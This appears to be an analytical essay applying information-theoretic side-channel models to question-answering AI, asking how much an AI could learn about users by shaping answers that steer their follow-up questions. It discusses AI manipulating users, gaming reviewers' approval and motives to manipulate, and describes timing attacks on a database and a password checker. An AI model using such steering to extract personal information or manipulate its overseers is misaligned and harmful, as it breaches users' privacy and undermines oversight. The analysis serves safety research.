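# Adaptive attackers and AI answers that steer users' next questions

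## What a question-answering AI can learn from the questions it is asked

Each question an AI is asked reveals something about the person asking, such as what they know, what they do for a living, or what has just gone wrong. A follow-up question depends partly on the previous answer, so an AI that only answers questions can still influence what it learns about the user next. Cryptographers have studied a similar situation, in which an attacker chooses a device's inputs to work out its secret key. Information theory provides the units for measuring how much the attacker learns.

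Suppose someone types "My PC wants money to free my locked files" into a support chatbot. The chatbot explains that this is ransomware, a program that encrypts files and demands payment, and adds that organisations holding medical records may have to report the attack. The person then asks how long a dental practice has to report it. Although the person never describes themselves, their first message suggests that they have little technical knowledge, and their second suggests that they work at a dental practice. They might never have revealed their workplace if the chatbot had only discussed the locked files.

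The wording of that first message comes from *ProfiLLM* (David, Meidan and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that estimates users' knowledge of computing from how they phrase things. The paper rates that message 2 out of 5 for expertise and "How can I decrypt .locky files encrypted by ransomware?" 5, though both users have much the same problem. Over 1,315 conversations, a single message closed 55–65% of the gap between the estimated and true scores. Real people would probably be harder to assess, because the users were language models told to write at an assigned level of skill, and the researchers discarded conversations that did not fit. In the tuning runs, the error after five messages on a subject was about the same as after one. The chatbot was trying to fix computer problems and did not try to draw its users out, so later messages may mostly have repeated what the first revealed.

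There is also evidence that answers change what people reveal next. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated 300 users with profiles from US census records. Each user brought the same series of requests to a support assistant that could consult notes on earlier sessions and to one that could not. In the opening message of a session, before the assistant had replied, users stated a personal fact outright at nearly the same rate in both settings (21.2% and 20.5% of messages). In later messages, the rates were 18.5% with notes and 12.1% without. The assistant had not been told to extract information. A language model played these users too, although a pilot with eight human participants had results in the same direction.

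### Why some researchers want AI that knows little about people

Most chatbot users would accept some of this, since an assistant that knows its user gives more useful answers. But some safety researchers see reasons to want a capable AI to know little about humans. *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Kumar and Garrabrant, then at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines an advanced AI that designs a transit system for a new city. Its designers first test it on made-up cities, and the plans look good. If the AI knows about transport and nothing about people, that is decent evidence that the plans are good. If it also has a detailed model of what people approve of, it may have found a plan that suits the reviewers better than the passengers. They compare this to a student who studies past papers instead of the material, so that a high mark is weaker evidence of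 what the student knows. They also worry about bugs, because an AI that goes wrong has much better means of deceiving or manipulating people if it knows a lot about human psychology than if it knows only engineering.

They do not regard these arguments as decisive, and not everyone accepts the conclusion. In the conversation *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replies that an AI will tend to learn about humans if they oversee its reasoning, so keeping it ignorant of them means giving up that oversight, which might be a more important safeguard. Shah also doubts that there is a plausible path to success with very little human modelling, but would still push AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Some current proposals take the opposite approach. LawZero's *The Scientist AI*, for example, describes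 a predictive model of everything observable, including human behaviour.

A solver, as the term is used here, is an AI that people use only to answer questions in some domain, and that ideally learns nothing about them. Training a solver only on mathematics and chemistry would keep out a lot of human data, but users' questions would bring some back in. Kumar and Garrabrant noted that even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever set them. A long series of questions from one person carries more, and *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) points out that personal details in chatbot conversations can reveal unexpected things when combined.

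A solver that answers a few dozen of a chemist's questions about polymers might well learn what that chemist knows, wants and tends to overlook, though it will not learn general human psychology from them. Because the chemist will also judge the answers, that knowledge would make the audit less independent.

### Measuring what a query gives away

Kumar and Garrabrant state both of their main arguments in terms of mutual information, which has an exact definition. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014) define the standard terms in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*. The secret, X, is whatever the observer does not know, which here means the facts about the human that a solver could infer. The prior is the probability that the observer gives to each possible value of X beforehand. A channel is a table with a row for each value of the secret and a column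 for each thing the observer might see. Each entry is the probability of seeing that thing if the secret has that value. After seeing something, the observer uses Bayes' rule to turn the prior into a posterior, the revised probabilities.

In a simple example, a user is equally likely to be any of eight types, so each type has a prior probability of 1/8. Four of the types work with computers professionally, and the AI can tell without error from the wording of a query whether the user is one of those four. The posterior probability is then 1/4 for each of the four types in the user's half and 0 for the other four.

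Shannon entropy measures how uncertain the observer is, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

For eight equally likely types this comes to 3 bits, and for four it comes to 2. Mutual information is the entropy before the query minus the average entropy after it, where the average runs over all the queries that might have arrived:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

In the example, that is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Boreale and Pampaloni, in *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, define leakage this way, as the average drop in uncertainty, and allow any measure of uncertainty that is continuous and concave. Concavity means that if a coin toss decides which of two processes generates the secret, the observer's uncertainty is at least the average of the uncertainties for the two processes. Leakage is therefore never negative. A single surprising query can leave an observer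 less sure than before, but queries cannot increase uncertainty on average.

Another way to measure the leakage is to give the observer one guess. The guessing probability is the chance that the best guess is right. Before a query arrives, this is the largest probability in the distribution. Afterwards, it is the largest probability given the query, averaged over the possible queries. In the example, it rises from 1/8 to 1/4. Min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first, which here is log₂ 2, or 1 bit again.

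The two measures agree in this case because the query splits equally likely types into equal halves without error. If the wording misleads one time in four, each type in the half it suggests has a posterior probability of 3/16, and each of the others has 1/16. Mutual information falls to about 0.19 bits, the guessing probability is 3/16, and min-entropy leakage is about 0.58 bits. If the query is instead free of error but shows only whether the user is one particular type, such as the dental receptionist, mutual information is about 0.54 bits, because seven times in eight the observer learns very little. The guessing probability is 1/4, the same as when the query split the users evenly without error.

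The two measures can disagree by much more than this. *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels* (Bultan, 2021), a set of university lectures, compares two small programs that handle a secret 64-bit number. The first prints the whole number if it is a multiple of eight and otherwise prints 1, while the second always prints the last nine bits. The second leaks slightly more by Shannon's measure (9 bits against about 8.2), but the first leaks far more by min-entropy (about 61 bits against 9). Which program is worse depends on whether one cares more about the typical user or about the one in eight whose secret the first program reveals completely.

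Min-entropy is odd in its own way, because it measures only the ratio by which the chance of a correct guess rises. Alvim and colleagues point out that a rise from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰ counts as 10 bits, and so does a rise from about one in a thousand to certainty. Nobody would worry about the first. It therefore seems sensible to measure leakage in Shannon bits by default and to report the guessing probability alongside them.

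### From side channels to conversations

The time and power a device uses to encrypt a message can depend on the device's secret key. An attacker who measures them is using a side channel. Köpf and Basin, in *An information-theoretic model for adaptive side-channel attacks* (2007), describe the device as a function that takes a fixed key and a message and returns an observation. The attacker chooses a message, sees the observation, and can use it to choose the next message, so a plan of attack looks like a branching tree. In Boreale and Pampaloni's more general terms, the attacker takes an action and receives an observation, and a strategy is a rule for choosing the next action based on the observations so far.

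Those words fit a conversation if the solver takes the attacker's place:

| In the model | Side-channel attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Whoever sends the messages | The solver |
| Secret | The key | Facts about the human |
| Action | The message fed to the device | The solver's answer |
| Observation | The measured time or power | The human's next query |
| What responds | The device | The human |

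The AI counts as the attacker even though the human asks the questions, because the human holds the secret and the AI receives observations that depend on it. "Attacker" describes a role in the model and doesn't imply intent. The assistants that Kaneko and colleagues tested had this role and were given neutral instructions. Whether an AI would have any reason to steer users is a separate question. The post *Oracle paper* takes the view that most designs for question-answering AI create a motive to manipulate.

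This analogy holds only as far as its assumptions do. Boreale and Pampaloni assume that the attacker knows the prior and how the device responds to every action. They also assume that the device is stateless, meaning that its response depends only on the current action and the secret, not on what happened before. A chip comes close to this, but a person remembers the last answer, may learn from it, and may start to wonder why the chatbot keeps returning to the same topic. Attackers can also send a device any message they like, while a solver has to answer the question it was asked, which should limit its choice of actions considerably. How badly these differences damage the model is an empirical question.

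The model does make it possible to ask a precise question. Köpf and Basin express an attacker's remaining uncertainty as a function of the number of interactions, and the same can be done with a solver. Count one answer and the query that follows it as one exchange. For n exchanges, compare three solvers that see the same opening query:

- N(n) is the leakage to a solver whose answers are neutral and do nothing to shape the next query.
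- F(n) is the most that a solver can learn with answers that do shape the next query, but which follow a plan settled before any query arrives.
- A(n) is the most that it can learn when each answer may depend on the queries so far.

How much larger is A(n) than N(n), and how much of the difference is due to adaptivity? The difference splits into two parts:

A(n) − N(n) = [F(n) − N(n)] + [A(n) − F(n)]

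The first bracket is the gain from influence, and the second is the adaptivity gap. The adaptivity gap is never negative, because a solver that can adapt can also follow a fixed plan.

The eight types of user show how the parts can be separated. The opening query reveals whether the user is a computing professional, which gives all three solvers 1 bit. If the answer is neutral, the follow-up uses the same professional or lay vocabulary and adds nothing, so N(1) is 1 bit. Suppose the solver can add one of two remarks to its answer. A remark about the duty to report lost records splits the four lay types into two pairs, those who ask about it and those who do not, while professionals already know the rule and ignore the remark. A remark about server backups splits the four professional types in the same way but means nothing to lay users. A solver that uses the same remark for everybody gains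 a second bit half the time, so F(1) is 1.5 bits. A solver that reads the opening query first can always pick the remark that works, so A(1) is 2 bits. The corresponding guessing probabilities are 1/4, 3/8 and 1/2.

Influence and adaptivity each add half a bit here, but only because each remark works on just one half of the users. If a single remark split both halves equally well, the solver with a fixed plan would also reach 2 bits, and adaptivity would add nothing.

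## Köpf and Basin's model of an attacker who chooses each step from the last result

The example with eight types of user was easy to work out by hand because the solver chose only once, between two remarks. Finding the most an attacker can learn is much harder when there are hundreds of possible actions and several steps. Köpf and Basin's 2007 paper shows how to calculate this maximum for a device with a secret key.

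### Partitions and strategy trees

In Köpf and Basin's model, f(k, m) is what the attacker observes when a device with key k receives message m, such as the number of clock ticks an encryption takes. They assume that the attacker knows f and has unlimited computing power. After sending m and observing o, the attacker can therefore check every possible key and rule out those that would have produced a different observation.

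Each message sorts the keys into groups in this way. Two keys are in the same group if they produce the same observation for that message. Every key belongs to exactly one group, so the groups form a partition of the set of keys, and each group is called a block. An attacker who sends a message chooses a partition and learns which block contains the key. Two messages that sort the keys in the same way are equally useful to the attacker, whatever the device does internally.

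In the tree that represents a strategy, the root is the full set of keys. The attacker chooses a partition of this set, and the tree has one branch for each block. Each branch leads to the keys in its block, and the attacker chooses another partition to split them. After n steps, each leaf holds a set of keys that the attacker still can't tell apart.

A fixed strategy is a tree in which every node at the same depth uses the same partition. The attacker sends the same list of messages whatever the replies, and combines the results at the end.

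Whether an attack needs to adapt isn't always obvious. In brute-force password guessing, an attacker can do just as well by writing out a list of different guesses in advance, because the attack continues only after a wrong guess and the attacker never has to choose between two ways of continuing. Bultan nevertheless gives it as an example of an adaptive attack, since each guess should differ from the ones before.

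### Four secrets and three ways to cut them

Köpf and Basin write Φ(n) for the expected uncertainty that remains after the best possible attack of n steps. The initial uncertainty minus Φ(n) is the best adaptive leakage. They prove that Φ(n) never rises as n grows.

If there are N equally likely keys, the remaining uncertainty in bits depends only on the sizes of the blocks at the leaves:

remaining uncertainty = Σ (|B|/N) log₂ |B|

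Here |B| is the number of keys in block B, and the sum runs over all the leaves. A leaf with one key adds zero to the sum.

Their example has four possible secrets, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and three available partitions. Each of them cuts the list at one point:

- {1} and {2, 3, 4}
- {1, 2} and {3, 4}
- {1, 2, 3} and {4}

If the secrets are equally likely, the attacker starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. Cutting in the middle always leaves two secrets, or 1 bit. Cutting after 1 or before 4 identifies the secret a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves three candidates, so the expected uncertainty is ¾ × log₂ 3, or about 1.19 bits. The middle cut is best, so Φ(1) is 1 bit. A fixed strategy does equally well with one step, because there are no earlier results to use.

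The adaptive attacker chooses the second step based on the result of the first. If the secret is in {1, 2}, they cut between 1 and 2, and if it is in {3, 4}, they cut between 3 and 4. Either way they then know the secret, so Φ(2) is 0.

An attacker with a fixed plan has to choose both cuts in advance. If they choose the middle cut and the cut after 1, the blocks are {1}, {2} and {3, 4}. Half the time they still have two candidates, which leaves half a bit of uncertainty on average. The other two pairs of cuts also leave half a bit, so no fixed plan does better. With a third cut, they would always be left with one candidate.

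| Steps | Bits left, best adaptive | Bits left, best fixed | Guessing probability, adaptive | Guessing probability, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The adaptivity gap at two steps is half a bit, because the partition that separates 1 from 2 does not separate 3 from 4. Another of Bultan's examples has the same four secrets but only two partitions. One splits the secrets into {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and the other splits them into {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Together they identify every secret, so a fixed plan is as good as an adaptive one. The size of the gap therefore depends on which partitions the device makes available.

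Köpf and Basin also define Φ(n) for other measures of uncertainty. One is guessing entropy, the average number of guesses an attacker needs when trying the candidates from most to least likely. In the example it starts at 2.5 guesses, and after two steps it is 1 for the adaptive attacker and 1.25 for the one with a fixed plan. Another, marginal guesswork, is the number of guesses needed to reach a chosen probability of success, such as 90%. The best attack may depend on the measure, since an attacker who wants to shorten the average search can prefer a different partition from one who has a single guess.

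### Why the best attack is hard to find

The example has only 27 two-step adaptive strategies, because the attacker chooses from three partitions at each of three points in the tree (the root and the two nodes below it). The number grows quickly with more steps and more messages. If each message has two possible results, a five-step strategy has 31 such points. With 256 messages to choose from at each point, there are 256³¹ strategies, or about 4.5 × 10⁷⁴, compared with about 10¹² fixed lists of five messages.

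In general, if |M| is the number of messages, |K| the number of keys and r the largest number of blocks in any partition, the time for a brute-force search grows in proportion to:

n × |M|^(rⁿ) × |K| × log |K|

The number of steps appears in an exponent of an exponent, so the calculation becomes hopeless after a few steps even for tiny devices.

Köpf and Basin therefore use a greedy approximation. At each node, the attacker chooses the partition that leaves the least expected uncertainty after the next step, ignoring all later steps. The running time is proportional to n × r × |M| × |K|². For five steps, 256 messages and 256 keys, this is about 170 million basic operations, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. In the example with four secrets, the greedy attacker makes the middle cut first and then finishes, so the approximation gives the exact answer.

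The greedy attacker can also do badly, because a step that reveals little by itself can make a later step more useful. Suppose a user lives in one of five countries, works in one of four fields and has one of 16 specialisms within that field, all independent and equally likely. Asking about the country reveals about 2.3 bits, and asking about the field reveals 2. The attacker can also send a questionnaire specific to one field, which identifies the specialism of anyone who works in that field and gets "not applicable" from everyone else. A questionnaire chosen without knowing the field reveals about 1.8 bits on average. With two questions, the greedy attacker asks about the country and then the field, and learns about 4.3 bits. An attacker who asks about the field and then sends the right questionnaire learns 6 bits. With more fields and finer specialisms, this gap can grow without limit.

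An attacker could carry out the greedy attack, so the best attack must do at least as well. The approximation can therefore make a device look safer than it is, but never less safe.

For a question-answering AI, it probably matters more that the greedy approach takes little computation than that the exact one takes a lot. A solver could learn a lot about someone by choosing, at each turn, the answer whose likely follow-ups would reveal the most, without planning the whole conversation.

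### Timing and power attacks on hardware

Köpf and Basin tested the method on simulated circuits. Some multiply integers, and others multiply and exponentiate in finite fields, a kind of arithmetic common in encryption. The keys and messages were between two and eight bits long. For each length, a simulator recorded how many clock ticks every combination of key and message took. Köpf and Basin then used the greedy approximation to estimate how many guesses an attacker would still need after each measurement.

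In the integer multiplier, each doubling and each addition takes one clock cycle, and the circuit performs an addition only where the key has a 1. The running time therefore reveals only the number of 1s in the key, called its Hamming weight. Every message sorts the keys into the same groups, so a second measurement adds nothing and choosing messages adaptively doesn't help the attacker. For an 8-bit key, the Hamming weight gives the attacker about 2.5 bits of information and reduces the expected number of guesses from 128.5 to about 26.

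The field circuits have nested loops, and their timing is more complicated. One measurement reveals more than the Hamming weight but does not determine the key, and a second can reveal the rest. A designer who tested such a circuit with a single measurement would badly underestimate the danger.

The same model covers power attacks, because a power reading sorts the keys into blocks just as a running time does. The 2007 paper analyses hardware under both timing and power attacks. In the longer journal version (2011), Köpf and Basin also measure how much a security protocol leaks, so the method is not limited to physical side channels.

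Eight bits is far shorter than any real key. The calculation has to list every key, which is impossible in practice for a 128-bit key. Köpf and Basin instead look for a regular pattern in the results for small sizes and extrapolate it to larger ones. This is reasonable if the circuit has the same structure at every size, but it can't guarantee that a full-sized device is safe.

### Computers that find the attack themselves

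In *Synthesis of Adaptive Side-Channel Attacks* (2017), Phan, Bang and colleagues avoided listing the secrets by using symbolic execution. This runs a program on symbols instead of actual values and records the condition for taking each path. If a program compares a secret h with an input l, one path has the condition h ≥ l and the other has h < l. Software can then count the secrets that satisfy a condition without going through them one at a time.

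To cover adaptive attacks, Phan and colleagues give each later input a name that depends on the observations so far. The next input is l₁ if the first response is fast and l₂ if it is slow. In a fixed strategy, l₁ and l₂ must be equal. One symbolic run then describes every possible strategy, and an optimisation program searches for the values of l, l₁ and l₂ that leak the most.

This works for much larger sets of secrets, but the running time still grows quickly with the number of steps. For a simple comparison program with a million possible secrets, the full search took about 15 seconds for ten steps, two minutes for eleven and almost 20 minutes for twelve. At thirteen, it exceeded the one-hour limit. Phan and colleagues therefore use greedy versions too.

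One of their tests was LawDB, a database of law enforcement staff supplied by the US defence research agency DARPA. Anyone can search it for ID numbers in a chosen range. The database never shows the restricted IDs of undercover employees, but it writes to a log whenever a search range includes one, which noticeably slows the response. The restricted ID had 98 possible values, and the program found an attack that always identifies it in seven searches. Six searches with two possible results each can distinguish only 64 values, so seven is the minimum.

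That attack came from a greedy search that maximised Shannon leakage. A greedy search that instead maximised the number of distinguishable results produced an attack that needed 17 searches. In the example with four secrets, all three cuts produce two blocks and raise the guessing probability to 1/2, so an attacker who goes by either number has no reason to prefer the middle cut. If they cut after 1, they are no longer guaranteed to learn the secret in two steps. The attacker's choice of measure can therefore matter a great deal, even when each measure seems sensible.

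Phan and colleagues assume perfect measurements, but real response times vary with server and network load. Bang, Rosner and Bultan (2018), in *Online Synthesis of Adaptive Side-Channel Attacks Based On Noisy Observations*, deal with this in two stages. The attacker first runs a copy of the server and measures the response time for each distinguishable kind of behaviour 1,000 times, to learn how often each response time occurs. During the attack, the attacker keeps a probability for every possible secret. They choose the input with the largest expected leakage, time the response, update the probabilities with Bayes' rule and repeat. This strategy is greedy, and the attacker works out only the branch they are on instead of the whole tree.

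With noise, an observation makes some secrets more likely and others less likely, but no longer rules any out completely. In a small example with a secret between 1 and 24, the attacker sends 17, 20, 18, 19, 20 and 19, and their uncertainty falls from 4.33 bits to 0.07. In Köpf and Basin's model, sending 19 or 20 again would be pointless because the device would respond exactly as before. With noise, repeating an input helps the attacker check a doubtful result, and the method does this without being explicitly programmed to.

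Bang and colleagues also attacked LawDB, using a real server and 100 possible IDs. The attack took 25 searches to find the restricted ID, 92. A misleading response time at the fifth search led the attacker to infer that the ID was probably between 64 and 76. The next few searches focused on that range and found nothing, so the attacker shifted probability to other IDs. This was one run with one secret, and the setup differed slightly from the earlier study's, but it suggests that noise can make an attack several times longer without preventing it.

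In a harder test, the attack targeted a program that checks a password letter by letter from left to right and takes slightly longer for each letter that matches. The attack found a four-letter password among 475,254 possible strings in 77 attempts. The attack has to be adaptive because tests of the second letter mostly reveal little until the attacker knows the first.

### What the attacker has to know

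Köpf and Basin, like Boreale and Pampaloni, assume a stateless device whose responses the attacker knows in advance. In their original model the key also never changes, and measurements contain no error. Phan and colleagues make the same assumptions and justify them by saying they want to find the strongest possible attack. An attacker who knows less about the device, or has a worse clock, should not be able to do better than that attack.

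This makes Φ(n) a useful worst case for a security engineer, provided that the calculation includes everything the attacker can observe. If the engineer considers only running time and the attacker also measures power, the attacker has finer partitions and may learn more than Φ(n) indicates. The approximation also has to be accurate, since a greedy estimate can overstate how much remains secret.

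Bang and colleagues allow for noise, but their attacker still needs the program's source code and a copy of the server to practise on. The secret also has to stay the same during the attack, because otherwise earlier measurements could lead the attacker to the wrong value. A solver has no copy of its user to practise on, although it may have seen the responses of many similar people.

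## How much faster an adaptive attacker learns than one with a fixed plan

In Köpf and Basin's example with four secrets, an adaptive attacker learned half a bit more in two steps than an attacker with a fixed plan. With other sets of actions, the gap can be zero, or so large that the attacker with a fixed plan needs a thousand steps to learn what the adaptive one learns in two.

### When the attacker can ask any yes-or-no question

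Suppose the secret is a whole number from 0 to 7, with each number equally likely, and the attacker can ask any yes-or-no question about it. An adaptive attacker can find it in three questions by halving the candidates each time. They might ask whether the number is at least 4, then whether it is at least 6 (after a yes) or at least 2 (after a no), and finally whether it is the larger of the two numbers left.

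A fixed plan does just as well. In binary, the numbers run from 000 to 111, and the attacker can decide in advance to ask whether each of the three digits is a 1. The three answers give the secret. No strategy can be faster, since a yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit and there are three to learn. The answer to the second question is yes for 2, 3, 6 and 7, which splits each half of the list evenly, so the attacker doesn't need to know which half the secret is in. *Non-Adaptive Policies for 20 Questions Target Localization* (2015) reaches the same conclusion for a target anywhere on a line, if all the answers are true.

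When some answers are wrong, an adaptive attacker does not necessarily learn faster than one with a fixed plan. Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman (2012), in *Twenty questions with noise*, describe two strategies that both minimise the expected entropy after a given number of noisy answers. One adapts by repeatedly halving the current probability distribution, while the other asks a fixed list of questions. If one answer in four is wrong, each question gives about 0.19 bits with either strategy. They also prove that the greedy approach is optimal here, so an attacker gains nothing by planning more than one question ahead.

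The adaptive strategy can still reduce variance faster, even when it gains no more bits. Suppose the target is a point between 0 and 1, one answer in four is wrong, and the first answer puts the target in the upper half. Asking for the target's second binary digit and asking whether the target is above the new median (about 0.67) provide the same expected information in bits. But the median question reduces the expected variance by about 16%, and the digit question by only 6%. *Unequal Error Protection Querying Policies for the Noisy 20 Questions Problem* (2016) proves that, among questions that split the probability in half, the median question always gives the largest immediate reduction in variance. An attacker who wants a rough figure for someone's income might therefore benefit from adapting.

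When answers are more detailed, an adaptive attacker can learn slightly faster than one with a fixed plan. In *Probabilistic Group Testing under Sum Observations* (2014), the attacker searches for several hidden objects by asking how many of them are in a given set. With two objects, the best fixed plan yields 1.5 bits per question, and any adaptive strategy averages less than log₂ 3, or about 1.58. For any number of objects, an attacker using the best fixed plan learns at least half as much as one using the best adaptive strategy.

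An adaptive attacker also learns no faster than one with a fixed plan if one action is better than all the others whatever the secret is, because both can just repeat that action. The exact condition, from *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (2012), is that the attacker could imitate the result of any other action by adding noise to the result of the best one.

### When each question cuts the list in one place

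The attacker does much worse with a fixed plan if the only questions allowed have the form "Is it at most k?" Each question now cuts the list of eight numbers at one point. A fixed plan with n different cuts produces n + 1 blocks. Since the attacker can guess only one number in each block, the guessing probability is the number of blocks divided by eight:

fixed plan: (n + 1)/8

binary search: 2ⁿ/8, for up to three questions

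A binary search doubles the number of blocks with each cut because the attacker always cuts the block that contains the secret. An attacker with a fixed plan has to spread the cuts over the whole list, even though only one of the resulting blocks contains the secret.

| Questions | Guessing probability, fixed | Guessing probability, adaptive | Bits, best fixed | Bits, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
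| 1 | 2/8 | 2/8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 4/8 | 1.56 | 2 |
| 3 | 4/8 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5/8 | 1 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

With about a million possible secrets (2²⁰), an adaptive attacker can find the right one in 20 questions by binary search. An attacker who fixes 20 cuts in advance learns about 4.4 bits and then has around a 1 in 50,000 chance of guessing the secret. To be certain of the answer, a fixed plan needs more than a million cuts.

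*Quantifying Information Flow for Dynamic Secrets* (Mardziel, Alvim and colleagues, 2014) calculates the same effect in an example where police look for a drug dealer's stash. The stash is in one of eight places along a line from east to west, and a stakeout at any place reveals which side of it the stash is on. After a set number of stakeouts, the police raid the most likely place. The paper calculates the chance of a successful raid for all 40,320 fixed orders in which the police could visit the eight places. The chance rises by the same amount with every stakeout, except for the one at the end of the line, which reveals nothing. If the police instead choose each stakeout after seeing the last result, they carry out a binary search, and their chance of success grows exponentially.

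The order of the cuts in a fixed plan matters more when leakage is measured in bits than when it is measured by the chance of a successful raid. Three evenly spaced cuts divide the eight places into four pairs, which leaks 2 bits, while three cuts at one end leave three single places and a block of five, which leaks about 1.55 bits. The police have an even chance of a successful raid in both cases.

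Computer scientists often define the adaptivity gap as a ratio instead of a difference in leakage. For a list of N secrets, a fixed plan needs N − 1 questions and an adaptive attacker needs log₂ N, so the ratio is (N − 1)/log₂ N. *Interactive Submodular Set Cover* (2010) finds a worst case of at least the same order, N/ln N, for a broad class of problems in which a learner asks questions until it has met some goal. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) shows that the ratio can be of order n/log n, where n is the number of available actions, even in problems with diminishing returns, where no question becomes more valuable as answers come in.

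### Envelopes that say where to look

Boreale and Pampaloni give an example in which the gap is even larger. Someone puts a secret bit in one of N numbered envelopes. Every other envelope contains a note with the number of the envelope that holds the bit. The attacker can open any envelope.

An adaptive attacker needs at most two openings to see the bit. They open any envelope, and if the bit isn't there, they open the one named in the note. An attacker with a fixed plan of two openings also learns where the bit is, but can't use this information because they chose both envelopes in advance. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and equally likely to be in any of the N envelopes, they see it with probability 2/N, so they learn 2/N bits about it on average. With 1,000 envelopes, they learn 0.002 bits on average and guess the bit correctly with probability 0.501.

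An attacker with a fixed plan has to open all N envelopes to be certain of seeing the bit. Boreale and Pampaloni put the number at N − 1, but that leaves a 1/N chance that the bit is in the last envelope. The attacker would then know where the bit is without having seen it.

The gap is huge when measured in openings but less than one bit when measured in information, because there is only one bit to find. If the envelope instead holds a message of 1,000 random bits, the adaptive attacker learns all 1,000 in two steps, while the attacker with a fixed plan learns 2 on average. The adaptivity gap can therefore be arbitrarily large, even with only two steps.

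Similarly, with the questionnaires in the previous section, no fixed pair of questions does better than the greedy attacker, because the choice of questionnaire depends on the answer about the field.

### How much longer a fixed plan has to be

An attacker who can't adapt can make up for it by taking more steps. Boreale and Pampaloni prove a limit on how many more they need. Take any adaptive strategy of length l, and let d be the number of distinct actions that appear anywhere in its tree. Then there is a fixed plan that leaks at least as much, with a length of:

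- d × l steps in general
- d steps if the responses contain no noise

In the proof, an attacker with a fixed plan collects every response that the adaptive attacker might need and then simulates the adaptive attack. The attacker takes each of the d actions l times and keeps a separate list of the responses to each. Afterwards, they start at the adaptive strategy's first action, take the first unused response from that action's list, and follow the matching branch to the next action. They repeat this until the strategy ends. The lists can't run out, because a strategy of l steps uses no action more than l times.

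For every possible secret, this paper attack is as likely to follow each branch as a live one, so the attacker learns as much from it, on average, as an adaptive attacker would. The unused responses can't make the attacker less certain on average, because the measure of uncertainty is concave. Without noise, repeating an action always gives the same response, so one copy of each action is enough.

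The proof treats a response on the list as equivalent to a live one, which requires the device to be stateless. Suppose the adaptive attacker would take action A and then action B, while the attacker with a fixed plan may have taken A, C, D and E before B. This doesn't matter if the device's response to B depends only on the secret. But if the device remembers C, D and E, the recorded response may be one that the adaptive attacker would never have seen, and the attack worked out on paper no longer reproduces the real one. The theorem therefore does not automatically apply to conversations, because a person who has already heard four other remarks may react differently to the fifth.

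Both of the large gaps above show that the limit for noiseless responses can't be improved in general. A binary search of eight numbers uses seven different cuts, and a fixed plan needs all seven. The adaptive strategy for the envelopes could open any of the N, and a fixed plan has to open them all. But in other cases the limit is far higher than necessary. The adaptive attacker who could ask any yes-or-no question might also use seven different ones, yet a fixed plan can identify the number with three questions about its binary digits. The limit misses this because the proof builds the fixed plan only from actions in the adaptive strategy, even when other actions would work better.

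Boreale and Pampaloni conclude that if a system offers only a moderate number of actions, testing it against fixed strategies may be enough. This is reasonable if the attacker has time for the longer fixed plan. The theorem is much less reassuring if the system limits the number of queries, because it compares plans of different lengths and doesn't bound the gap between adaptive and fixed plans of the same length.

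d counts only the actions that the strategy might use, so a very large choice of actions is not a problem in itself. A five-step strategy with two possible responses at each step has at most 31 points where the attacker chooses, so a fixed plan can match it in 31 steps without noise or 155 with noise, even if there are billions of possible actions.

### The ceiling that both kinds of attacker share

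Some secrets look the same to an attacker whatever they do. Boreale and Pampaloni call two secrets indistinguishable if every action produces the same responses with the same probabilities for both. This sorts the secrets into groups, and the most that any attacker can learn is which group the secret belongs to. The leakage ceiling is therefore:

ceiling = U(X) − U(X | group)

where U is the chosen measure of uncertainty. In Shannon bits, it is at most log₂ K if there are K groups.

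Adaptivity lets an attacker learn faster, but with unlimited steps, the ceiling on what they can learn is the same as with a fixed plan. If there is no noise, an attacker can reach the ceiling by taking every action once, in any order. If there is noise, they can get as close as they like by repeating the whole list of actions, because the average responses gradually reveal the group. This result also depends on statelessness, because averaging requires the attacker to repeat each action under the same conditions.

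Boreale and Pampaloni illustrate the theory with an attacker who has ten patients' hospital records, without names, and wants to find out which is John Doe's. The attacker can ask a truthful source for Doe's ZIP code, age or discharge date. Two pairs of patients match in all three respects, so the answers can separate the records into only eight groups, and the attacker can learn at most log₂ 10 − 0.4, or about 2.92 bits.

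In the paper's example, an adaptive attacker asks for the ZIP code and then for either the date or the age, depending on the answer, and learns 2.45 bits. An attacker with the fixed plan used for comparison asks for all three and learns 2.92 bits, but doesn't need to ask for the date, because ZIP code and age are enough to separate all eight groups.

| Queries | Blocks | Bits | Guessing probability |
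|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 6 | 2.52 | 0.6 |
| Illustrative adaptive strategy, two queries | 6 | 2.45 | 0.6 |
| ZIP code and age, fixed | 8 | 2.92 | 0.8 |
| All three, fixed | 8 | 2.92 | 0.8 |

So this table has no adaptivity gap at two queries. Even a single question about age gives slightly more information than Boreale and Pampaloni's adaptive strategy, which they say isn't optimal. The example shows that comparing an adaptive strategy with a fixed one can be misleading without first finding the best of each.

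### Finding the best strategy by working backwards

Boreale and Pampaloni also show how to calculate the best adaptive strategy. Write V(l, p) for the most that an attacker can learn in l steps if their current probabilities for the secret are p. With no steps left, this is zero. Otherwise it satisfies a Bellman equation, which is an equation that defines the value of a long plan in terms of the values of shorter ones:

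V(l, p) = maxₐ [ Iₐ(p) + Σ pₐ(y) V(l − 1, pᵃʸ) ]

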